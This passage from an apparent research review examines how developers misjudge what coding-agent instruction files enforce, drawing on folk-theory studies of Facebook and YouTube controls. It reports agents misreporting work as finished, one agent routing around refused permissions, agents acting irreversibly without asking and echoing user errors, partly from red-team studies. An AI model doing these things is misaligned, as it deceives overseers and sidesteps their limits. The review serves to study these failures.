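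The survey and the interviews involved different people, and survey respondents chose from a list while interviewees talked for 30 to 45 minutes. The difference in results therefore doesn't establish that people claim to understand agents until an interviewer presses them, though that may be true. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly. They also point out that people usually overestimate their own understanding, which is a reason to distrust the 73.0% figure regardless of what the interviews found.

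The interviews better show what people meant by understanding. One participant, P05, said they understood "only observable things" and not what happened internally. Another knew the basic principles of machine learning but was unsure what the code editor did with them. A third said that nobody could really perceive which instructions an agent's subagents (other agents to which it hands part of the work) were using. This gap matters for anyone who relies on an instruction file, because a rule can influence a subagent only if it is in that subagent's input.

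Practitioners generally learned about an agent by examining what it had done. In the survey, 73.9% manually reviewed its changes and 67.0% checked its logs or displayed reasoning. Such reviews can show whether an agent followed an instruction on a particular occasion, but they provide much less evidence of whether anything would have stopped the agent from violating it.

In the same survey, 62.6% of respondents doubted that agents did what they claimed to be doing. Since 73.0% claimed full understanding, at least 41 of the 115 respondents gave both answers. The answers are compatible, as one respondent wrote that they understood the technical setup but still sometimes doubted the agent's account of its actions. But the overlap shows that a developer's claim of full understanding is a poor guide to whether they trust the agent, and it makes it less plausible that developers are simply naive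 and overconfident.

Salerno and colleagues report no survey question about whether written instructions bind an agent. The nearest result is that 50.5% of respondents set limits in advance, for example by "establishing guardrails through configuration or skills". A configuration setting can enforce a limit, whereas a skill is only stored text. The survey combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many respondents relied on each. One interviewee described directories the agent "can't touch" and commands it can't use, but these limits could have been set either way.

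The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts, Reddit and other social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong opinions about agent permissions.

### What developers write and rewrite

How developers handle instruction files also gives some clues about what they believe the instructions do. Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners who had configured rules for AI code editors, after inviting more than 2,000 people whose public projects contained such rules. When asked what prompted them to change the rules, 77.78% selected correcting the AI's errors, and 48.48% said they added a rule only when the AI made a mistake.

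The researchers also examined 504 changes to rules in public projects. They classified 32 of these, or 6.35%, as corrections, and 22 of the 32 added a new rule instead of editing or deleting an old one. The claim that developers usually respond to errors by adding prohibitions therefore depends on few cases.

Cai and colleagues suggest that correction is more prominent in the survey than in the repositories because frustrating experiences are easier to remember. Much of the difference may simply come from what each figure counts. The survey counted people who had ever corrected an error by changing their instructions, and each could select several reasons, whereas the repository figure is a share of individual changes with one reason each. If every developer made one correction for every 15 other changes, the survey figure could be 100% while corrections made up about 6% of the changes. The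 repository figure may also miss some corrections, because developers don't have to mention an AI error in the commit message when they add a rule in response to it.

A developer who responds to a broken rule by adding another behaves as if better text would solve the problem, but need not believe that the text is binding. A new line takes little effort to write, and instructions often do change what agents do. In the survey, 79.80% of respondents said that maintaining rules had significantly improved the quality of their code. Only 18.18% reported that the AI frequently ignored the rules or that the rules had unwanted side effects. The survey combined these two complaints, so the share who had noticed the AI frequently ignoring rules could be even lower.

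Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found the same accumulation in a larger set of instruction files. Developers changed 67.4% of the CLAUDE.md files in more than one commit. A typical change added 57 words, while the median number of words deleted was below 15.

About 48 of the 332 Claude Code files that the researchers labelled by hand (14.5%) contained security instructions, while 75.0% contained instructions about testing. Developers may know better than to rely on a text file for security, or they may not think about security when they write one. The figure doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't measure how many developers try to restrict agents through text, because the security label covered advice on vulnerabilities and good practice in general, and a rule such as "never push to the main branch" might have counted as development process instead.

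Some developers may give up on security rules. In Cai and colleagues' data, developers rarely changed such rules, but 61.90% of the changes were deletions, the highest share for any category except performance. Cai and colleagues think that abstract security rules work badly in plain language and that developers turn to dedicated checking tools instead. But the percentage represents only about 13 of 21 changes, and developers may delete a rule for many other reasons.

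### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. Using a language model, they found 6,623 cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. Of these, 863 (13.0%) were violations of explicit instructions. This was the second most common of the 23 types of failure, after agents continuing to run without making progress.

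A user who complains that an agent ignored an instruction presumably expected it to comply, but users seldom say whether they expected it to comply every time or nearly every time. Users who expected the agent to ignore them had less reason to post. The number of complaints therefore depends on how often agents break instructions, how much users mind and how surprised they are.

Mittal and colleagues grouped instruction violations with similar failures, such as departing from an approved plan. This group's share of all reported failures fell from 31.43% to 20.65% over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, as the researchers suggest, but the share could also have fallen because users reported more failures of other kinds. If the group stayed at 31 reports while the total rose from 100 to 150, its share would fall from 31% to about 21%. Reports of agents wasting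 time or resources did grow as a share of the total.

The researchers say that the Reddit counts do not measure how common each failure is. They checked this in a second study, in which 73 experienced agent users read short scenarios and said whether they had encountered each type of failure. The ranking of failures by Reddit count had essentially no correlation (0.03) with the ranking by how many participants had encountered them.

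Participants' memories were no more reliable. At the start of that study, they described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure of the kind under study, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. After they read the scenarios, each type was recognised from experience by at least one participant. For instance, nobody had mentioned excessive praise or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had encountered it. A developer's forecast should therefore be checked against recorded runs, not against the developer's memory of past sessions.

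The second study also asked what participants would do differently after a failure. Changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy, at 36% of proposals. When an agent had overstepped its authority, however, participants tended to propose changing its permissions. This suggests that many experienced users distinguish asking an agent not to do something from taking away its ability to do it.

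Personal experience of failures does not seem to push users towards enforced controls. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards better instructions and more checking. Mittal and colleagues interpret this as pragmatism by people who have found remedies that work. It could equally be that permissions are inconvenient to set up, or that the failures people had experienced were mostly mild. Participants who had experienced a failure did rate it as less severe.

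### Five recurring beliefs

These sources point to five beliefs that could lead a developer to rely too much on an instruction. None of the studies asked developers whether they hold these beliefs, so the table lists indirect signs of each one and reasons to be careful about inferring it.

| Belief | Signs that developers hold it | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The file is configuration | Half of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues set limits through "configuration or skills" | The survey offered the two as a single option |
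| Stronger wording binds | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce a file with "NEVER", "ALWAYS" and "DO NOT" in capitals; most corrections that Cai and colleagues found added a rule | A developer may expect emphasis to help without expecting it to bind |
| An acknowledged rule will be kept | Users report agents that departed from a plan they had agreed on, according to Mittal and colleagues | Most respondents to Salerno and colleagues doubted what agents claimed to be doing |
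| A rule once read stays in force | 57.58% of the respondents to Cai and colleagues said that rules save them from repeating context | One respondent had set up a test for lost context |
| "Ask first" works as a lock | A participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues planned to "require approval" before the agent expanded a task | The participant may have meant a setting in the harness |

The evidence is strongest for the first two beliefs and weakest for the third. How these beliefs arise is a separate question from how common they are or how wrong each one is.

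Unlike a configuration file, an instruction file has no program that applies its settings, and the model also receives other instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of the layers of instructions in coding agents, notes that files such as AGENTS.md may repeat or contradict the vendor's instructions, which can also conflict with one another. A developer who treats the file as configuration would expect its settings to take precedence when instructions conflict.

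Specialists sometimes describe instructions as binding too. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who then asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. The paper says the system prompt "would override the user's request", but training only makes a refusal likely. The wording is probably shorthand, and a developer who calls a line in CLAUDE.md a "guardrail" may be using shorthand too, so vocabulary alone is weak evidence of a mistaken belief.

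Stronger wording may well make a model follow an instruction more often. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a chatbot that guided people through reflection exercises under a system prompt telling it not to be overly agreeable. In a first study, with only a mild caution in the prompt, the chatbot validated what the user had said in 84% of its turns. In a second study, with firmer wording, this fell to 52%. The participants also changed between the studies, so the wording may not account for the whole drop. Even with the firmer wording, the chatbot still did what the prompt discouraged about half the time.

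In the same research, the prompt also told the chatbot to ask gently challenging questions, but it did so in only 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of the participants completed all four activities without being asked one. The people who coded the conversations often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, so the exact figure is unreliable. These instructions concern a chatbot's manner, which may be harder to change than whether an agent runs a particular command.

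When an agent acknowledges an instruction, it only generates more text and doesn't create a rule in the harness. For example, a developer may type "never commit without running the tests", and the agent may reply "Understood, I'll always run them first" but then commit without running them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes this pattern as verbal commitment without behavioural execution. It also distinguishes between producing the right outcome and following the procedure the user asked for. If an agent delivers working code without running the tests as it promised, the developer sees the code but may not see that the tests were skipped.

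Asking the agent how confident it is would not help much either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of completing tasks. Some predicted 77% success but achieved 22%. An agent with that success rate that always stated 77% would have a Brier score of 0.47, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The experiment measured success at tasks, not obedience to rules, but it gives reason to doubt agents' forecasts about themselves.

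Developers who believe that a rule stays in force are partly right, because a harness normally keeps the main instruction file in the model's input. But McMillan found that adherence can still decline over a session, and compaction may remove rules that a developer gives only in chat.

The respondent who tested for lost context had told the AI to use a special title. If the title stopped appearing, that was a sign that the context window had lost important instructions. A missing title is a good reason to restate the rules, but a title that still appears shows only that the agent is following that one easy instruction. The agent might still fail to ask before a deletion.

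The instruction "ask first" is easy to confuse with an approval prompt, because a harness can also ask the user before an agent acts. Unlike the harness's approval prompt, the instruction works only if the model recognises that the action it is about to take calls for a question. Among the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, 276 (4.2%) involved agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without asking.

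Even a real approval prompt may cover less than the user thinks. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex in a mode meant to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner concluded that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found another permitted way to finish the task. The practitioner expected refusing particular actions to rule out the whole approach, but could not tell whether the agent's new route respected those refusals.

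## What have studies of recommender and other algorithmic systems shown about folk theories?

Nobody seems to have compared what developers expect of an instruction with what their agents do, but researchers have studied a similar gap in recommender systems for more than a decade. These systems select which posts, videos or products to show each user. Users cannot inspect how the systems choose, and they try to steer them with clicks, settings and habits whose effects are hard to see.

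### Awareness of the filter

Early research tested whether people knew that software was choosing for them. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend had shared a public story and to say whether it would appear in the participant's News Feed. Twenty-five participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook left stories out.

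Some of these participants thought they had missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too seldom. Seven assumed that friends who never appeared in their feed did not post, and one had taken a friend's apparent silence to mean the two weren't close.

The researchers then showed participants what Facebook had hidden, using a tool called FeedVis that put all of their friends' stories beside the ones in the feed. When the researchers emailed participants two to six months later, 21 of the 30 who replied said they had started to manipulate what they saw. Some liked a friend's posts to keep that friend in the feed, for example. The follow-up relied on what participants reported, so it doesn't show whether any of these tactics worked.

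People did not seem to learn about the filter just by using Facebook for a long time. Eslami and colleagues found no noticeable link between awareness and years on Facebook, number of friends or the share of friends' stories that appeared in their feeds. All 15 participants who knew about the filter had adjusted their feed settings, and they opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. Seven participants managed a Facebook page or group, where they could see how many people each post had reached, and all seven knew about the filter.

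A sample of 40 could easily miss a modest link between years of use and awareness of the filter. It is also unclear whether changing the settings made people aware of it, since people who already know about a filter have more reason to change its settings. Still, 25 people had used the product without learning that it had a filter.

### What the theories contain

The participants who knew about the filter had ideas about how it worked and acted on them. One avoided interacting with certain people so that their posts would disappear from the feed. Another believed that a picture posted without a comment was less likely to reach friends. A third thought the feed had room for a limited number of people, so unfollowing one would bring in another.

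*First I "like" it, then I hide it*, also based on interviews with 40 Facebook users, identified ten such folk theories. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017), a set of notes on a talk by one of the researchers, only two were considered useful. These were "personal engagement", the idea that users see more of the people they interact with, and "control panel", the idea that a user's settings shape the feed. Both gave users something to do, although according to the notes the tools for doing it were poor.

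Interviews can reveal that a theory exists but not how many people hold it. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) ran surveys of 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597 people about how they thought of the Facebook News Feed and Twitter. They collected metaphors for each system, then used factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to go together, to find the theories behind them. A similar survey could show how many developers think of an instruction file as configuration and how many as advice.

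### A slider that did not filter

Users can rarely tell whether a feed control works, and *The illusion of control* (2018) tested how they respond when it doesn't. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with a slider marked "Popularity". One version of the slider selected posts by popularity, while the other showed them in random order. Participants were more satisfied with the feed when a slider was present, whether or not it worked. They often blamed themselves when the feed did not match their expectations, with both the working and the random controls.

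The effect on satisfaction was much smaller in a later test. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on 762 people from a panel that represents US households. The team included Kristen Vaccaro, who had led the 2018 research. Each participant browsed a feed for 60 seconds with no control, a working slider, a fake slider, or a button that only swapped the first two threads.

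In the original experiment, the fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, with a 96% probability that it was below 0.45. Hsu and colleagues then copied more of the original design, including the unexplained slider, in follow-up experiments with Twitter users, and the effect was still small.

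They suggest that some of the original effect came from a real benefit. The 2018 feed displayed ten posts at a time, so a participant who never touched the slider saw only those ten. Moving even the fake slider brought up new posts. The 2025 feed scrolled without end, so using its sliders offered less extra benefit.

A small effect remained among participants who moved the fake slider, whose estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. Only 28% of those who had the slider used it, and because they chose to, they may have differed from the others in ways the analysis did not capture.

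*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also casts doubt on the idea that people feel in control whenever they get to choose. Across its 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube's controls have an effect, though a smaller one than many users want. In the Mozilla study *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested four of them with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the group, or no signal in the control group.

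The researchers counted a later recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a video the volunteer had rejected. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the method, 24 research assistants classified 44,434 pairs of rejected and recommended videos. Mozilla reports the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
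|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that bad recommendations made up only about 2.3% of the pairs in the control group. If the reductions in the table apply to that rate, the strongest signal would lower it to about 1.3% and the weakest to about 2.0%.

Because volunteers were assigned to groups at random, the signals probably caused these differences. Tubefilter (2022) points out that the volunteers may not represent YouTube users in general, and that Mozilla competes with Google, YouTube's owner. Mozilla also overstates its results at one point in its summary. It reports that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all and adds, "They're right," but every signal had some effect in the experiment.

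The definition of a bad recommendation is also demanding, because under it one press must suppress every similar video from then on. By its own account, YouTube never promised that much. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints".

A fairer test of "Don't recommend channel" is whether the same channel comes back. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.1% of later recommendations in the group that sent this signal, roughly a quarter of the control group's share of about 0.4%. Mozilla could not rule out that some volunteers watched the channel again after rejecting it, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

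Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch videos on a topic and then tested ways to remove that topic from the accounts' recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. In Mozilla's experiment, which used a different method, it was the weakest button and prevented only 11%.

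The automated accounts used one strategy repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each in a study lasting almost seven months, and they presumably watched a wider mix of videos. The two teams also measured success differently. Both figures may be right for their own conditions, in which case the button's effect can't be summarized in a single number.

### What YouTube users concluded

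Mozilla also asked volunteers what they had tried and what had happened, and its report *‘Nothing changed’* covers 2,757 responses. Among the people who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt no effect on their recommendations, 27.6% felt a change, and 23.0% reported mixed results. These people had chosen to install a tool for criticising YouTube, so the percentages are weak evidence about users in general. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 US adults and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Those who did know rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

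Many of Mozilla's respondents had developed their own tactics. They searched for topics they wanted to see more of, opened new accounts to watch particular videos, or avoided hovering over a video in case YouTube counted that as interest. Some avoided videos they would have enjoyed because they feared YouTube would recommend too many similar ones.

A user would find it very hard to tell by observation whether such a tactic works. Suppose that 2.3% of recommendations are bad and a button prevents 43% of those. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a user would have to check about 2,800 recommendations before pressing the button and 2,800 afterwards, even if the recommendations were independent of each other. If the button prevented only 11%, the user would have to check about 52,000 before and 52,000 afterwards. Volunteers in Mozilla's experiment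 received an average of about 25,000 recommendations each over the whole study.

With so little usable feedback, people can easily see patterns that aren't there. Among respondents with mixed experiences, 23.7% said that unwanted videos went away and then gradually came back. One concluded that the algorithm was "incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". But the experiment found no sign that the controls became less effective over time. A button that always lets through more than half of unwanted videos could give the same impression, because the user would notice a period without unwanted videos and then see another one.

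Some of these respondents blamed themselves when unwanted videos returned, because they had clicked on something they shouldn't have. Others blamed YouTube for giving such clicks too much weight. The self-blame resembles what the 2018 slider experiment found, but these users could have been partly right, because YouTube does take account of what people watch.

### Settings that cover less than users assume

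Mistakes about privacy settings can have worse consequences than an unwanted video. Hsu and colleagues describe several cases in which a setting did only part of what people believed it did. Facebook let users restrict data sharing to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. In another case, people who switched off Facebook's "ads based on data from partners" believed that this stopped the company from tracking them, but it didn't.

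These users were mistaken about the scope of the control. The "Friends Only" setting could have blocked every non-friend on Facebook and still allowed access through apps, so someone who tested it by asking a stranger to look at their profile would have been reassured.

Hsu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people shared more information when they had finer control over who received it. This suggests that a control can affect how much risk people take, as well as how they feel. However, this is a single result about personal information, and the control people had in that experiment was real.

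### Theories about chatbots and language models

More recent research on folk theories has also examined language models. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These theories then shaped how they used the chatbots.

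Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that experts have folk theories too. Lin uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not the expertise of the person giving it, and a researcher can hold an informal theory alongside a technical one. Each of the six misconceptions stretches something true too far. For example, developers do train language models to predict the next token, but this doesn't mean that a product built around such a model can only complete text.

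Two of the six bear directly on instructions. One concerns memory. People tend to think a model remembers either everything about them or nothing. Using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anything it seems to remember comes from the context window or from separate storage that the product provides. Lin recommends asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it. When a developer corrects an agent in chat, the product's storage and reuse of information determine whether the correction reaches the next session.

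Fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The other misconception is that it adds a removable safety filter to a neutral core. This is partly right, because products can also have separate filters. But a developer who believes it and hears that a model was trained to follow instructions could expect a separate component to catch violations.

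Lin's paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how many people hold each misconception. Lin finds signs of the misconceptions in academic publishers' AI policies, but some of these readings are strained. For instance, SAGE warns that language models could reproduce chunks of existing text without citation, and Lin suggests that this warning encourages people to picture a model as a lookup table. But the warning is accurate, and a publisher could give it without picturing a model that way.

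Lin summarises some direct evidence from users. In earlier studies, people confused generating text with searching for it and misunderstood what each kind of memory stores. Human-like cues in an interface also changed their judgements of accuracy and risk.

### Wrong theories that help

A folk theory can be wrong about how a system works and still lead people to do something useful. Eslami and colleagues cite research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby photos. The feed actually showed so many because the photos were popular. Blocking the mothers would still have led to fewer baby photos in the feed, but it would also have hidden the mothers' other posts.

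Users also have little choice but to rely on some theory, because YouTube does not publish how much weight its system gives to each button. Mozilla notes that many researchers treat the tactics users devise as legitimate attempts to gain some control over a system whose owner knows far more about it than users do. On this view, a theory should be judged by whether people who act on it do better than they otherwise would.

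That standard is reasonable but harder to meet than it seems. The baby-photo theory led to an action with a visible result. Most of the YouTube tactics did not, and a person who gives up enjoyable videos to influence the algorithm may gain nothing. A theory can also be useful for one decision and harmful for another. A developer who believes that the harness checks every command against the instruction file has a good reason to write clear prohibitions, and Qu and colleagues found that clear limits reduce overreach. But the same belief is harmful if the developer concludes from it that a permission rule is unnecessary.

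### How far the comparison with agents holds

People misjudge the scope of controls, and this is the finding that applies best to agents. Users misjudge YouTube's channel button and Facebook's privacy settings in this way, and agents have controls with the same structure. For example, the Codex sandbox restricts the shell tool but not tools from MCP servers. A developer who tests the sandbox with a shell command would see it work, just as a Facebook user would see that strangers are locked out. Nobody has measured how often developers make this mistake, but the mistake doesn't depend on anything specific to feeds.

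Using an agent for a long time is also unlikely, by itself, to reveal how it works. However, the 62.5% rate from the Facebook study does not apply to developers who use agents. The study's participants were ordinary users in the early 2010s who had no reason to look for a filter. Developers can read logs, and sometimes the harness's source code, which makes them more like the seven participants who managed pages. They also know they are using a language model, even if they misunderstand what surrounds it.

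Feedback is noisy for both agent instructions and recommender controls, but a developer can often see straight away whether an instruction about style has an effect. In McMillan's experiment, agents never wrote the requested comment without the instruction and wrote it in about two-thirds of functions with it, so a developer would notice the difference within a few functions. A YouTube user would need thousands of recommendations to detect the effect of the most effective button.

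A developer who writes a prohibition is in much the same position as the YouTube user, because the agent would usually have avoided the prohibited action anyway. When Qu and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 on scenarios designed to provoke overstepping, the model stayed within bounds in 84.2% of them without a statement of scope and in 96.1% with one. If the statement never made things worse, about seven in eight of the runs that stayed within bounds with it would have done so without it. The proportion would be higher in everyday work, where less provokes overstepping. A developer who credits the instruction for all of these runs makes an error that feed users also make, though the feed studies can't show how common it is among developers.

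The comparison is also weaker because a feed user gives indirect signals, while an agent's user writes a command with a literal meaning. Mozilla noticed that its two stronger signals, "Don't recommend channel" and "Remove from watch history", could be read as instructions, and the two weaker ones as preferences. But "Not interested" worked best in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so explicit commands may not work better in general. These results also concern what YouTube's software does with a signal, not what users expect. That people expect stricter obedience when they have written the command themselves is still a conjecture.

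Unlike a feed, an agent can also tell a user that it has understood a rule, explain why it broke one and promise to do better. The studies of Facebook and YouTube therefore don't show how such replies affect what people believe. The chatbot research is closer, since participants drew conclusions from their conversations and human-like cues influenced judgements of risk, but those participants were not relying on a written rule to protect their files.

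Little evidence supports the idea that writing a rule is reassuring in itself. The equivalent would be the fake slider, whose effect almost vanished on retesting. Self-blame may be a better candidate. A developer whose agent breaks a rule can always blame the wording, and many do respond by editing the file. Some of them are right, because wording often does matter, but we can't tell from the evidence on feeds which ones.

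The companies' incentives differ too. A platform that earns money from attention may have reason to give little weight to a request for fewer videos. A company that sells a coding agent wants it to follow instructions, and many agents come with permission settings that users can turn on. YouTube offers viewers nothing comparable, so a developer would be wrong to adopt the sense of futility that many of Mozilla's respondents felt.

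The biggest difference is how much harm a mistake can do. A viewer who misjudges a button sees another unwanted video and can press the button again, so trial and error is a sensible way to learn. A developer who learns this way on a live database may lose it at the first error. But developers, unlike viewers, can test their beliefs safely by giving the agent a copy of the database with invented records, asking it to clear out the old ones, and seeing whether it asks before deleting them.

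## How do mistaken beliefs about instructions form and persist?

A developer who never runs such a test has to judge an instruction by what the product calls it, how the agent replies to it, how the last few sessions went, and what other developers recommend. All of these can make an instruction seem more dependable than it is. Experiments have tested parts of this process, but none has followed developers as they form beliefs about their own instruction files.

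### Names that suggest enforcement

Instruction files are called "Rules" in four of the five AI code editors that Cai and colleagues studied, and "Steering" in the fifth, Amazon's Kiro. Developers also speak of "guardrails". Other software applies a firewall rule or a permission rule whatever the circumstances, so it is natural to expect an AI agent to apply its rules the same way.

The files also look like configuration. They sit in project folders such as .cursor/rules, and Kiro creates three of them automatically. A programmer who edits a real configuration file can usually expect the program to apply the new value or report an error. That expectation misleads the programmer when a model interprets the file.

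This explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether developers would expect less of the same file if its vendor called it "Advice". The closest evidence comes from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

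The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had touched on, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what they had heard.

Participants who saw the tool video were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39) than those who saw no video (4.70), and the machine video had a similar effect (5.15). Words like "rules" and "configuration" are closer to the language of tools than to that of companionship, so they might make developers overconfident that they can control the agent without leading them to think of it as a person. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, though, because the tool video explained which tasks suit language models.

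Changing what people believed did little to change how they acted. In a second experiment, 604 participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model that was wrong half the time and contradicted itself half the time. They gave the same answer as the model about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen, except that those who had watched the machine video were less likely to agree with self-contradictory answers (57%, compared with 62% across all participants). Both experiments tested the effect of a single video on laypeople, so they can't show how years of working with files called "rules" would affect a programmer.

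### Replies that sound like commitments

When a person answers a request with "Understood", that is some evidence that they will remember and comply. A developer may treat an agent's reply the same way, but how well it predicts compliance depends on how closely the model's statements about itself match what it does.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to 12 language models and then tested their behaviour. To measure sycophancy, for example, they asked each model to judge a moral dilemma, presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model switched sides. Only about 24% of the links between questionnaire scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

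When the researchers also prompted the models to be agreeable, the models' questionnaire answers described them as far more agreeable, but the prompt had only a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy. A prompt to show self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. An instruction can therefore change how a model describes itself much more than how it behaves.

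"Understood" may still be some evidence that an agent will follow an instruction. Han and colleagues tested broad traits, whereas developers usually ask for something specific, and McMillan's experiment showed that specific instructions do change what agents do. Han and colleagues also based their predictions on human psychology, and a model could be consistent in its own way without matching them. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier and did not use extended reasoning. The largest models tended to match the human pattern more often, one of them 82% of the time.

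In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents their own email accounts, chat access and command lines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent, Ash, announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. It could not have kept this commitment because it had no way to ignore messages.

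Another agent, Mira, wrote that it would stop fulfilling one researcher's file requests and called this a "lesson learned". The researchers found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it is unclear whether Mira would have followed it later. A developer's correction in chat may also be lost if the agent doesn't save it.

Agents can also wrongly report that they have finished a task. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. It wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. Shapira and colleagues chose and provoked these cases to show what can go wrong, and they ignored the security recommendations for the agents' software. The cases therefore don't show how common such failures are.

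Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from randomly selected real coding sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. The paper's other figures imply that about one in five individual claims was inaccurate.

Inaccurate claims often accompany real work, which makes them harder to notice. In one session, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, and reported that it "should start normally". The test had passed, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it in the real program. A developer who relies on such reports to check whether an agent followed an instruction will sometimes conclude that it did when it did not.

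Outright pretence seems to be much rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests in which agents could take a shortcut that only looked like finished work. For most of the 14 combinations of model and harness, there was no run out of 12 in which the agent took the shortcut and reported the job as done. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' result, because they also counted smaller errors, such as a wrong number of files.

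Reports of failure may deserve more trust than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that acknowledged partial completion or failure.

When a developer asks an agent why it ignored a rule, the agent may say that it overlooked the line and will be more careful. That answer could easily be a guess, even though it sounds like a diagnosis and a remedy. In Yang and colleagues' collection of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 25 had presented a guess about a technical cause as an established fact.

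Pressure from the user can also produce apologies and promises. When a researcher rejected each apology from an agent named Ash, Ash offered larger concessions and eventually agreed to leave a chat server, although only an administrator could remove it.

Agents may also leave a user's mistake uncorrected. In *Low-Cost Assays*, users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's harness and in all six in another. If a developer said that the harness enforces CLAUDE.md, an agent could also fail to correct them, though the paper did not test this case.

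### Too few runs

Success is persuasive even when there is little of it. Suppose an agent has asked before deleting anything in 20 runs out of 20. If its true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs is (1 − q)^20. The 95% upper limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − q)^20 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

An agent that fails about one run in seven would still produce 20 clean runs in a row about 5% of the time, so the developer's record can't rule out a failure rate that high at the usual standard of evidence.

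When q is small, it is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q for small q. This shortcut gives 15% for 20 runs, which is slightly too high, and 3% for 100 runs, which is nearly exact.

The true rate may be much lower than the upper limit. But n must include only the runs in which the instruction mattered. If the agent had a reason to delete something in just three of the 20 runs, the upper limit is 63%.

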